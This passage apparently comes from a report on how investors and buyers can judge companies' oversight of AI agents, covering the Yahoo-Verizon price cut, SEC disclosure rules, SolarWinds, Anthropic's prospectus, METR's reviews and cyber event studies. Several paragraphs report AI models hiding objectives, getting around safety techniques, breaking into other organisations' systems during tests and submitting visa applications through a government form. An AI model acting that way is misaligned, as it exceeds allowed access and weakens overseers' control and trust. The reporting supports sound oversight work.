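Verizon's purchase of Yahoo's operating business shows how one buyer responded to a control failure that had little to do with financial accounts. In late 2014, hackers associated with Russia stole the personal data of hundreds of millions of Yahoo users. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018), Yahoo's security team found out within weeks and told senior managers and lawyers, but the company did not tell its investors or auditors. Yahoo neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

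During due diligence in the summer of 2016, Verizon asked Yahoo about past data breaches, and Yahoo sent a spreadsheet listing four minor ones. On July 23, Yahoo agreed to sell its operating business to Verizon for $4.826 billion in cash. Yahoo stated in the contract that, to its knowledge, there had been no breach that could reasonably be expected to have a material adverse effect on the business.

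The contract gave Verizon almost no protection after closing. According to the proxy statement Yahoo sent shareholders before their vote, two rival bidders had wanted Yahoo to compensate them for false statements, but Verizon had not asked for this. Verizon's bargaining power therefore came from the possibility that it would refuse to close.

On September 22, 2016, Yahoo disclosed the theft of data from about 500 million accounts. By November 8, Yahoo and Verizon had provisionally agreed to split certain liabilities evenly, and in return Verizon would give up its right to abandon the deal over the breach. In early December, Verizon paused the talks because Yahoo was investigating further stolen files. On December 14, Yahoo disclosed a separate theft, from 2013, that affected more than a billion accounts.

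Verizon now wanted a lower price as well. On February 1, 2017, its chief executive suggested that a cut of up to $925 million, or 19%, could be appropriate. Yahoo's board refused to go that high, and eight days later the negotiators settled on $350 million, or 7.25% of the original price. Fortune's *Verizon Wanted a Much Bigger Discount on Its Yahoo Bid* (2017) reports that a Verizon spokesman declined to explain why the company had accepted less.

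The companies also divided liability for the breaches. Yahoo agreed to pay half of any cash liabilities incurred after closing from private lawsuits and from government investigations other than the SEC's, according to Verizon. Yahoo kept all the liability for shareholder lawsuits and the SEC investigation. In exchange, the companies agreed to ignore the breaches when deciding whether a material adverse effect had occurred, so Verizon could no longer use them to withdraw.

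Yahoo's remaining parent company, renamed Altaba, shared the cost of a settlement with users with Verizon. A judge rejected an initial version with a $50 million fund. CBS News' *Yahoo To Pay $117.5M In Latest Settlement Of Massive Breach* reports a $117.5 million replacement, to which the court gave final approval in July 2020, according to Mealey's (2020). If the companies split it evenly, each paid about $59 million. The SEC also fined Altaba $35 million in 2018 for failing to disclose the 2014 breach. Assuming an even split, the settlement, fine and price cut cost the seller about $444 million, or 9% of the original price, before legal fees and shareholder lawsuits.

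The $350 million cut was about six times Verizon's share of the user settlement. It presumably also covered repairs, lost users and the chance of far larger claims, since nobody knew in early 2017 how the lawsuits would end. Bargaining affected the figure too. Yahoo's board considered how long a lawsuit against Verizon would take and whether the other bidders would come back.

A single case can show that a buyer will lower its price over a failure that doesn't appear in the financial accounts, but not how large the discount usually is. Verizon was also reacting to an enormous data theft that Yahoo had concealed. A buyer that found poor security at a company with no known breach would have had a much weaker claim to a lower price. Such cases also rarely become public, because the buyer can bid less from the start.

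Due diligence also failed to uncover the breach. Verizon asked about breaches and got a false answer, even though Yahoo already had internal reports of the theft. An independent examiner with access to the security team's records might have found them. A buyer of a company that runs AI agents faces the same problem if it relies on the seller's answers without asking to see the logs.

### AI in merger contracts

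Merger contracts mention AI more often than they used to, but there is little evidence on how often buyers ask about oversight. Bloomberg Law's *Where AI Deal Terms Are Emerging in M&A Agreements* (2024) counted 73 clauses that mentioned artificial intelligence in publicly filed deals by late July 2024, compared with totals in the mid-50s in each of the three previous full years. That count includes any mention of AI, and no survey appears to have counted promises about oversight specifically.

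Some acquisition contracts contain specific statements about AI. Israel Desks' *THE US-ISRAEL* (2026), a legal review, describes agreements in which sellers promised that they had complied with their own AI policies and with the terms of outside AI tools. Sellers often also confirmed that employees had not entered trade secrets or sensitive personal data into external tools. Other agreements required a complete and accurate inventory of AI. The law firm Wachtell, quoted in *Acquisition Agreements* (2025), also sees a trend towards AI-specific statements, but notes that the usual statements on intellectual property may already cover many of the issues.

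These promises mostly concern data, ownership and employees' use of AI tools. The inventory comes closest to addressing oversight of AI agents, because a company that can't list its agents can hardly supervise them. A buyer could also ask for statements that every agent has a spending limit, that the logs are complete and that staff have tested the off switch. The seller could check these statements before signing, and a court could later decide whether they were true.

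Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* reports that buyers' due diligence now commonly covers AI policies, lists of tools, data flows and risk assessments, and that buyers seek indemnities for possible AI losses. Reed Smith, another law firm, recommends indemnities for matters such as training data rights and harm that the target's AI caused before closing, backed by separate escrows lasting 18 to 24 months. Reed Smith's recommendations are advice to clients, not evidence that sellers accept these terms.

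Training data matters most when the target develops AI models. If the target trained a model on data it had no right to use, the buyer cannot fix the problem by adding a control after closing. The buyer may have to pay the data's owners or retrain the model. By contrast, if a retailer's AI agent issues refunds without a cap, the retailer's buyer can set one on the day it takes over.

Morrison Foerster reports that insurers are asking for more detail on data sources, model governance and internal controls, and that some are considering exclusions for AI. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, says that exclusions have started to appear. In the example of the $100 million retailer, the usual escrow in an insured deal would be $0.5 million, far too little to cover an $8 million claim. If the policy excluded AI, the buyer would have to seek a larger escrow, an indemnity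 or a lower price.

An exclusion that insurers applied to every company would give sellers no reason to improve their oversight. Insurers would reward good oversight only if they removed the exclusion, or charged less, for targets that could show they supervised their agents well. An independent examiner's report could help a target show this, since insurers have little time to inspect a target before the parties sign.

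Contracts don't always become stricter as a risk grows. In the SRS Acquiom study, the share of deals with no representation on cybersecurity rose from 5% in 2024 to 22% in 2025. Fasken suggests that developments in AI may have made sellers more reluctant to give that representation. Sellers in a strong bargaining position could refuse promises about AI agents for the same reason. Ordinary commercial contracts have also been slow to change. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) found that AI-specific terms were rare among more than 670 technology agreements signed since the start of 2023.

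As of early December 2026, no buyer appears to have publicly cut the price of a deal because the target supervised its AI agents poorly. Private buyers seldom explain their bids, so some may have done it unnoticed.

### Why a buyer can charge for what investors cannot see

A shareholder who owns 0.01% of a retailer loses $1,000 if a poorly supervised agent costs the company $10 million, so spending $50,000 on an investigation would make no sense, even if the retailer allowed one. An acquirer would bear the whole $10 million, and under a confidentiality agreement it can read the agent's logs, interview the staff who review them and watch someone try to switch the agent off. Like an auditor, it can do this without public disclosure, but the seller must want the deal enough to cooperate.

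The buyer's ability to fix weaknesses after the purchase also limits the discount. If a missing limit on what the agents can do would cause large losses next year but would cost $0.5 million to add, the buyer will want about $0.5 million off the price, plus something for losses before the limit is in place. It is likely to want much more off for harm that the agents may already have done, or for missing logs that make such harm impossible to rule out.

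In the earlier example of a company with $2 billion of debt, a buyer would pay 1% more for a $1 billion division with independently examined controls. The Yahoo case suggests that this premium is high. If a serious hidden failure would cut the price by 7.25%, as it did at Yahoo, a buyer who takes 1% off for uncertainty must see about a one-in-seven chance of such a failure. The buyer's own due diligence would also remove some of the uncertainty without an outside report. If the company saved nothing on deals or on its audit, its loan spread would have to fall by 11.5 basis points to cover the $2.3 million annual cost of assurance. That reduction is near the top of the range that Choi and colleagues found for cyber risk.

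The calculation is much more favourable for a company that already plans to sell. A single $2.3 million examination would pay for itself if it raised the price of the $1 billion division by 0.23%. Several bidders could use the same report, and there may be many bidders. Yahoo, for example, signed confidentiality agreements with 32. A start-up whose owners expect to sell it within a few years therefore has a stronger reason to have its AI agents examined than a large listed company that nobody is likely to buy.

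## Which AI oversight failures are disclosed and who verifies them

An acquirer can read a retailer's AI agent logs before buying the company, but shareholders and bondholders have to rely on what the retailer publishes. The table shows how far the conditions that make accounting control reports usable also hold for AI as of early December 2026. Whether they hold depends largely on whether an agent works on the company's financial accounts.

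| Condition | Agents that work on the accounts | Other agents at a listed company | An AI developer's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined standard | Material weakness test, COSO | Voluntary standards only | Thresholds the developer sets itself |
| Duty to disclose | Yes, for a material weakness | Only general duties on material risks and cyber incidents | The same if listed, plus incident reports to the government |
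| Outside check | Auditor's opinion at larger companies | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Penalty for a false report | Criminal, if the certification is knowingly false | Fraud rules, for specific false statements | Fraud rules, for specific false statements |
| Comparable between companies | Mostly | No | Barely |

### Agents that work on the accounts

Hohl's statement of December 3 places these agents under the existing rules. According to 观点新媒体, he wants managers to govern AI tools through the internal control framework they already use. He accepts that the tools can speed up analysis and spot unusual transactions. But they are opaque, give answers based on probabilities, change over time and act on their own, and these traits can lead to errors and fraud. Until a company has enough evidence that a system is reliable, its staff should check the output more closely. They may later stop checking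 every item as it appears, but people must still supervise the system.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent post entries to its ledger. At first an accountant approves every entry, and later she wants to review only a sample. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are wrong, she needs to check about 300 randomly chosen entries and find no errors. If the supplier then replaces the underlying model, those checks are evidence about a system the company no longer uses. A company that cut back its checks without such evidence would have a control deficiency, and possibly a material weakness.

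The statement is a reminder, not a new rule. Ho, in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, reported that the SEC's accounting staff preferred reminders because the technology was changing so fast. An SEC official had already said in June 2025 that companies should assess the risks and be able to retrace the steps an AI system took, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). A company could not retrace all the steps of a refund agent with patchy logs.

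Investors should therefore learn of a material weakness in the oversight of these agents, but a company can describe it too vaguely to reveal that an agent caused it. If the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal, many companies will no longer need an auditor to confirm what managers report.

### Agents that do other work

The SEC once tried to use the law on accounting controls to punish poor cybersecurity. In 2020 SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, discovered that hackers had inserted malicious code into an update of its Orion product, potentially giving them access to thousands of customers. The SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer in October 2023. Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues (2025) explain in *SolarWinds Dismissed* that this was the first time the SEC had based an accounting control claim on technical security failings.

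In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal district court in Manhattan rejected the SEC's claim, which relied on the 1977 duty to maintain accounting controls. He held that failings in controls such as password rules "cannot reasonably be termed an accounting problem", as quoted in Debevoise's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024). He reasoned that the SEC's reading would extend the law to padlocks on storage sheds and safety measures at water parks, according to JD Supra's *New York Federal Court Refuses to Extend Accounting Controls Requirements*. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024) interprets the ruling as barring the SEC from bringing such charges over any control that is not specifically tied to financial accounting.

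The ruling may leave room to count some controls on agents that handle money as internal accounting controls. Mondaq's *Partial Motion to Dismiss Granted in SolarWinds* points out that the judge distinguished an earlier case in which the controls directly protected the integrity of the company's financial transactions. A cap on what a refund agent can pay out would seem to fit that description, but a rule that stops the agent from emailing one customer's address to another would not.

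The judge let the SEC proceed with one part of its case, which alleged that SolarWinds had made false, specific claims about its passwords and access controls in a "Security Statement" on its website. He dismissed the claims based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts, calling those statements "corporate puffery". The same distinction would apply to promises about AI agents. "We deploy AI responsibly" carries little legal risk, but "every agent has a daily spending limit" could be fraud if it is false. That risk makes the specific promise more credible to investors, but it also gives a company's lawyers more reason to delete it.

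No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. In 2025 the SEC conceded that SolarWinds had followed practices the statement described, and on November 20 it dropped the remaining claims for good. The SEC cited its discretion and the 2024 ruling, according to Inside Privacy's *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses SolarWinds Litigation*. No appeals court reviewed Engelmayer's reasoning, so another judge could disagree. But a company deciding how much to disclose about its agents is unlikely to expect the SEC to try the same theory again soon.

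Other disclosure rules cover some agent failures. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to report material cybersecurity incidents promptly and describe each year how they manage cyber risk. These rules could apply if a retailer's agent exposed millions of customer records, but probably not if it gave customers bad advice, signed poor contracts or rejected valid refund claims.

### Risk factors and Anthropic's prospectus

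Most of what listed companies tell investors about AI appears under "risk factors", the part of an annual report or prospectus that lists what could go wrong. A prospectus is the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

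Some of the warnings directly concern oversight. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. The company warns that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims it did not intend, could undermine that work or operate outside its controls. It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". It adds that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

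Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic's S-1 is. Nolan calls it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company going public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, because the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats misalignment as an ordinary business problem. He also points out that the core of the business plan, having AI help build better AI, is one of the main risks. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing covers the risks to investors but includes little about the risks to everyone else.

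Investors would find it hard to price AI oversight from developers' warnings because these are risk factors, which describe what could happen. A company with a material weakness, by contrast, has to state that its controls were ineffective on a particular date. Anthropic's warning about measuring alignment comes close to admitting a limit in its controls, but it gives no date or size. Another developer could copy the warning without having the same problem, or leave it out despite having a worse one. Ranking developers by the length of their warnings might penalise the most candid.

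Anthropic has published more specific admissions outside the prospectus. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous material, had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months. The company then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review for security specialists on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic identified a control that had failed, stated for how long, and revised its assessment of the consequences, which is much closer to a material weakness report than anything quoted from the prospectus. It made the disclosure under its own safety policy, however, and a developer without such a policy could have kept quiet.

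Voluntary disclosure also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. It noticed the missing transcripts only in August, while gathering material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Preparing for an outside review led the company to the missed incident, much as auditors found accounting weaknesses once Section 404 required tests for them.

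### What the SEC asks for and what it punishes

The SEC has no rule specifically requiring companies to disclose how they oversee AI. In June 2024, its staff said that existing requirements could apply where AI is material to a company. The staff said they would consider whether the company described its own risks rather than generic ones, and whether it had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that this guidance created no new obligations.

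SEC enforcement chief David Woodcock told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors. "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information," he said. Reuters did not identify any company under scrutiny. SEC lawyers are also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

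Past penalties have been small. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false or misleading claims about their use of AI. The SEC's total enforcement actions fell to 348 in the year to September 2026, and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The law firm warns clients not to assume that their risk has fallen, because the SEC's leaders regard the year as a starting point and want staff to open more cases that fit their priorities.

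The penalties in these cases were for false statements. A company may generally stay silent unless a specific rule requires disclosure or the omission makes another statement misleading. A retailer that never mentions its refund agent therefore takes less legal risk than one that describes the agent's controls in detail and gets something wrong.

On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how the board oversees it, if at all, and report separately on AI's material effects on internal operations and on consumers. The committee described current reporting as uneven. SEC chair Paul Atkins resisted, and has argued that without some limiting principle "a morass of information can do more to obscure than to illuminate", according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*. The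 SEC has not adopted the recommendation.

Atkins's worry has some merit, because the proposal would mostly reveal whether a board has a process. Nearly every large company could report that a committee reviews AI twice a year. The proposal would not require companies to say whether they can stop their AI agents, or to have an outsider check the answer. The request for a definition looks more useful. President Trump said in November 2026 that the SEC planned to make the term "super intelligence" mandatory (Bramwell, 2026, *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of 'Super Intelligence' Term*). The label alone would not tell investors whether a company is using it for a spelling checker or for an agent that can move money.

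Private developers publish even less. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) recommends reversing the 2012 changes that let large private firms avoid public reporting. It also calls for companies to disclose AI's material effects, with less emphasis on models' abstract capabilities. These proposals would widen the duty to disclose, but investors would still need someone to verify the disclosures.

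### Reports to the government

Since October 9, 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has required AI companies to report security incidents involving their models to the US government and to fix them. The task force calls this a national security obligation. It did not specify how it would enforce the requirement or what the penalties would be (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

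The announcement followed a report by Anthropic to the State Department. A model the company was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. A State Department official said that officials had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised any department systems. Anthropic's own report, published the next day, confirmed several incidents but did not name the affected systems. Investors learned which department was involved from an official who spoke to journalists.

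A report to the government informs investors only if someone publishes it. The task force could have hundreds of detailed reports while shareholders still knew nothing about how the companies compare. Officials may have good reasons to keep the reports secret, since describing how an agent got into a system could help others do the same. But officials could still publish counts, dates and the time each company took to respond.

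In mid-November the task force switched from threats to incentives, advising federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the news page of the software company Emergent. Officials feared that the threats discouraged companies from sharing information. They are also working with developers on a standard report format, which could eventually make incidents comparable.

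Limiting liability probably increases reporting, but it also reduces the fines that would give shareholders a reason to care. A company that can report privately, with protection from regulators, has even less reason to tell the public. The effect on prices would differ if the protection applied only to companies that also published a summary.

### Who checks the claims

Companies that want an outsider to examine their AI oversight have several partial options. One is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI. The standard requires a company to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An accredited body can certify that the company does this, usually for three years with yearly check-ups. The certificate covers the management system, so a retailer could hold one while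 its AI refund agent had no daily limit on the refunds it issued, provided the retailer had a process that should eventually catch the gap.

In a service-organisation report, an accountant assesses the controls of a supplier, such as a cloud provider. In the United States, a SOC 1 report covers controls that matter to the customers' own accounts, and a SOC 2 report covers security and, if the supplier chooses, matters such as privacy and the accuracy of processing. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. This could include testing whether an AI agent ever exceeded its refund limit during those months. Shareholders rarely see SOC 2 reports because suppliers normally give them only to customers and others who agree to keep them confidential.

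The nearest thing developers have to an outside examination is a review of their risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in steps that the risk from misaligned models is low. These steps include claims that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company's safeguards would probably catch certain kinds of harm. The conclusions use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", which are hard to compare with another developer's. Anthropic has also revised two of the thresholds it measures its models against since its previous report, which a company cannot do with the definition of a material weakness.

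In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

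Auditors sometimes find a company's controls ineffective but still conclude that its accounts are correct, because their own tests found no error that the controls might have missed. Investors can then trust this year's figures but have less reason to trust next year's. METR's reassurance is similarly short-lived, since it depends on abilities that developers are working to improve.

A later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, was based on far more access, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds. An investor could use such a finding because it compares a company's performance with a threshold the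 company set in advance.

The table compares these examinations with the auditor's opinion on accounting controls.

| Examination | What the examiner looks at | Who can read the result | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor attestation | Controls over financial reporting | Anyone | None |
| SOC 2 report | A supplier's security and related controls | Mostly customers, in confidence | Decides who receives it |
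| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The system for managing AI | Anyone can see a published certificate, but rarely the findings | Decides whether to publish |
| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anyone | Could veto or redact the review |
| METR's November review | The risk report and extensive internal data | Anyone | Could redact non-public information, but METR could reveal that it had |

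Anthropic did not redact the October review, and METR did not change its conclusions at the company's request. Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critical review appear. But a company's right to veto a review weakens such reviews as evidence even if the company never uses it, because investors cannot tell how many reviews companies have blocked. The terms of the November review partly solve this problem.

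METR's independence is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would fail the legal independence test for financial auditors. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR's critical findings suggest that these ties did not silence it, but a lender choosing between two developers would want rules that don't depend on the reviewers' character.

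In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI developer to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how developers train them. A nonbinding accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia signed with the White House task force also endorses independent audits.

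Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks such plans are premature. An auditor needs a claim that can be true or false, and developers do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a developer may have trained its model to do well on the tests. Cotra would rather have developers publish their evidence so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

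Her objection applies mainly to developers' claims about what their models would do. A retailer's claims are far simpler. An examiner can check whether a refund agent has a daily limit, whether the logs are complete and whether the off switch works. Accountants have used the same methods on computer systems for decades. Independent assurance is therefore possible now for companies that deploy agents, but assurance over the alignment of a leading model may have to wait for better science. METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, which is a step towards comparing developers.

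### Why companies keep weaknesses to themselves

Most companies in a study of accounting restatements had not reported weak accounting controls in time, despite a legal duty, an auditor and criminal penalties. Rice, Weber and Wu studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, according to Global Compliance News. Only 134 had reported a material weakness before the restatement. Of the other 525 (80%), 314 admitted to a weakness when they announced the restatement, by which time investors already knew that something had gone wrong.

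The companies that had disclosed a weakness before the restatement fared worse afterwards than those that had not. They were 5% to 10% more likely to face class action lawsuits and about 6% more likely to face SEC enforcement. Their top managers were 15% to 26% more likely to leave, and their auditors 6% to 9% more likely. The study suggests that a manager who has reported a weakness cannot later claim to have known nothing about it. It found no sign that companies were penalized for failing to report.

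The result covers only companies that restated. Some other companies presumably disclosed a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate, so early disclosure may have helped them. The companies that gave warnings may also have had the worst problems. Deliberately hiding a known weakness is riskier than failing to notice it, as Global Compliance News warns, but a manager could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to look too hard for weaknesses.

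A rough calculation, using some invented figures, shows how large the penalty for silence would have to be. A $10 billion company knows that it can't reliably stop its agents, and this has a 10% chance of causing a public incident. If the company discloses the problem, its shares fall by 0.46%, the drop that Weinberger measured for new accounting weaknesses, which costs shareholders $46 million. Disclosure also raises the chance that an incident leads to a $100 million lawsuit by 7.5 percentage points, which adds $0.75 million on average. Silence costs nothing unless an incident happens and someone proves that managers knew. If the chance of proof is 50%, the penalty for concealment would have to be about $935 million to make disclosure cheaper, compared with the $35 million that the SEC fined Yahoo's successor.

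The comparison is crude, partly because a company that discloses a problem may fix it sooner, but it suggests that legal protection for companies that report addresses the smaller part of the cost. In this example, the expected lawsuit accounts for less than 2% of the total and the fall in the share price for the rest. A private report to the government avoids that fall, so companies may welcome the White House's offer and still tell investors nothing.

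Investors could themselves penalise silence by assuming the worst of any company that doesn't report. This works only if companies with good oversight can prove it cheaply and investors know which companies have something to report. As long as hardly any companies publish an examination of their AI oversight, investors will see nothing unusual in a company that doesn't.

### Can incident counts tell good companies from bad?

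If companies did have to report, regulators might begin with the number of incidents. Two surveys from late 2026 suggest they would learn little from it. EY, which sells audits and consulting, surveyed 1,754 senior executives and officials in 25 countries. Of the organisations that use AI agents, 99% had at least one incident or near miss in the past year, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026). Fewer than half of the chief executives said they could immediately shut down an agent that went wrong.

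IBM, which sells AI systems and advice on governing them, commissioned a survey of 3,221 executives at large organisations in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. 80% said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders during the previous year, and 40% of those said their organisation had changed its AI policy in response. Three quarters of all respondents expected agents to make some decisions on their own by 2027, but only 37% said their governance could keep up with more agents. Nordqvist (2026) cautions in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* that the figures are self-reported, and that an organisation with an unchanged policy may still have retrained its staff or fixed its software.

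Both companies profit if executives worry about AI agents, and "near miss" is a vague term. But suppose the 99% figure is right and half of all organisations supervise their agents well. Even if every poor supervisor had an incident, so did 98% of the good ones. Learning that a company had an incident should then raise an investor's estimate of the chance that it supervises poorly from 50% to only 50.5%.

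Raw incident counts could mislead. A retailer with complete logs might have 10 incidents in a year and notice 9, while another with patchy logs has 30 and notices 6. If both report honestly, the second looks safer despite having three times as many incidents. The 80% in IBM's survey has the same ambiguity, because an incident reaches the board only if somebody recognises it and passes it on.

The ability to stop an agent would distinguish good supervisors from poor ones much better. Suppose half of companies are good supervisors, and 75% of good supervisors and 20% of poor ones can shut an agent down at once, which would be consistent with EY's "fewer than half". Learning that a company can do this would raise the chance that it is a good supervisor from 50% to 79%, while learning that it can't would lower the chance to 24%.

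A chief executive's answer to a survey needs checking, which an examiner could easily do by picking a running agent, asking staff without warning to stop it, and timing them. The examiner could also record how much money the agent can move in that time, and whether staff or customers discovered the company's past incidents. Lenders could use these results to compare two retailers, even if neither had yet suffered a loss worth reporting.

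## How share prices have reacted to cyber and AI failures

Shareholders rarely learn whether a company can stop its AI agents, but they hear about some failures. Changes in share prices around those failures are the most direct evidence of how shareholders respond to poor oversight. There are few AI failures to study, and most are recent, so it is better to start with cyber incidents, on which economists have run event studies since 2003.

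### The average loss after a cyber incident

*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) examined 776 cyberattacks on US listed companies between 2012 and 2022. The average company lost $309 million in market value on the day the attack made the news and $619 million over three days. The second figure is almost exactly double the first, so both may come from multiplying a rounded percentage by the same average company value.

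A few very large companies can dominate an average loss measured in dollars. If shares in a company worth $1 trillion fall by 3% and those of 99 others don't move, the average loss is $300 million.

*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) covers the same years and finds an average abnormal return of −0.89% over three days, with a median loss of $123 million. An earlier version, *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024), narrowed 106,248 newswire headlines about cybercrime down to incidents at 119 companies. For data breaches alone, the average fall was 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, which implies an average company value of roughly $146 billion. If the companies in the study of 776 attacks were about as large, its $309 million loss was only 0.2% of their value.

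These losses are still far larger than the usual cost of an incident. Romanosky (2016), whom Maréchal and colleagues cite, examined more than 12,000 incidents and found a median cost of $170,000 and an average of $6 million. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that shareholders worry more about lost customers or further incidents than about the cost of dealing with the incident itself.

### Two corrections that remove the significance

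Maréchal and colleagues cannot distinguish the average fall of 0.89% from zero after correcting for event-induced variance and cross-correlation. Without those corrections, a standard test gives a probability well below 1% that chance alone would produce so large an average.

Event-induced variance is the extra spread in returns that big news causes. After a breach, for example, some companies' shares drop sharply while others rise. A standard test assumes that a share fluctuates no more after the incident than it did in the months before. A corrected test uses the spread that researchers observe during the event, which is usually wider.

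Cross-correlation means that companies' abnormal returns move together, but a standard test treats every incident as separate evidence. If two hospital chains suffer breaches in the same week and a new health regulation pushes both share prices down, the test counts the regulation's effect as two independent reactions to a breach.

Both problems affect the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an average. In simplified form,

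standard error = (s / √n) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here s is the spread of abnormal returns between companies, n is the number of incidents and ρ is the average correlation between them. The table applies the formula to 100 incidents with an average fall of 0.89%. The values of s and ρ are invented.

| What the test allows for | s | ρ | Standard error, in percentage points | Probability of so large an average if incidents have no effect |
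|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 3.0% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.3% |
| Event-induced variance | 4.5% | 0 | 0.45 | 5% |
| Both problems | 4.5% | 0.02 | 0.78 | 25% |

Even a tiny correlation raises the standard error substantially and limits how much a bigger sample can reduce it. With a correlation of 0.02, the standard error in this example stays above 0.64 points however many incidents the researchers add.

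The right size of the second correction is debatable. Two companies' abnormal returns are unlikely to move together unless their incidents happen at about the same time, and these incidents were spread over eleven years. Maréchal and colleagues argue that the companies are similar enough for this correlation to matter. The lack of a significant effect also doesn't show that there was no effect. In the last row of the table, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 2.4% to a rise of 0.6%, and the best single estimate is still a fall of 0.89%.

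### Which incidents hurt

Shareholders seem to react most when a company loses customers' data. Maréchal and colleagues found a significant effect for data breaches but none for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's systems and demand payment. Campbell and colleagues (2003), whom they cite, found significant losses only when attackers had gained access to confidential data. Companies in the health sector lost an average of 5.2%. Health companies that suffered data breaches lost even more, though that result is only weakly significant. Because the study compared many types of incident, industries and years, one or two of its striking results could be due to chance.

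According to Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found that a successful attack lowered a company's share price more if its sales growth also fell, and less if its board had managed risk actively. Kamiya and colleagues also found that credit ratings fell. Lending and colleagues (2018) found that breached banks lost deposits and other breached companies lost sales. The shares of both groups underperformed by 3.5% over the following year.

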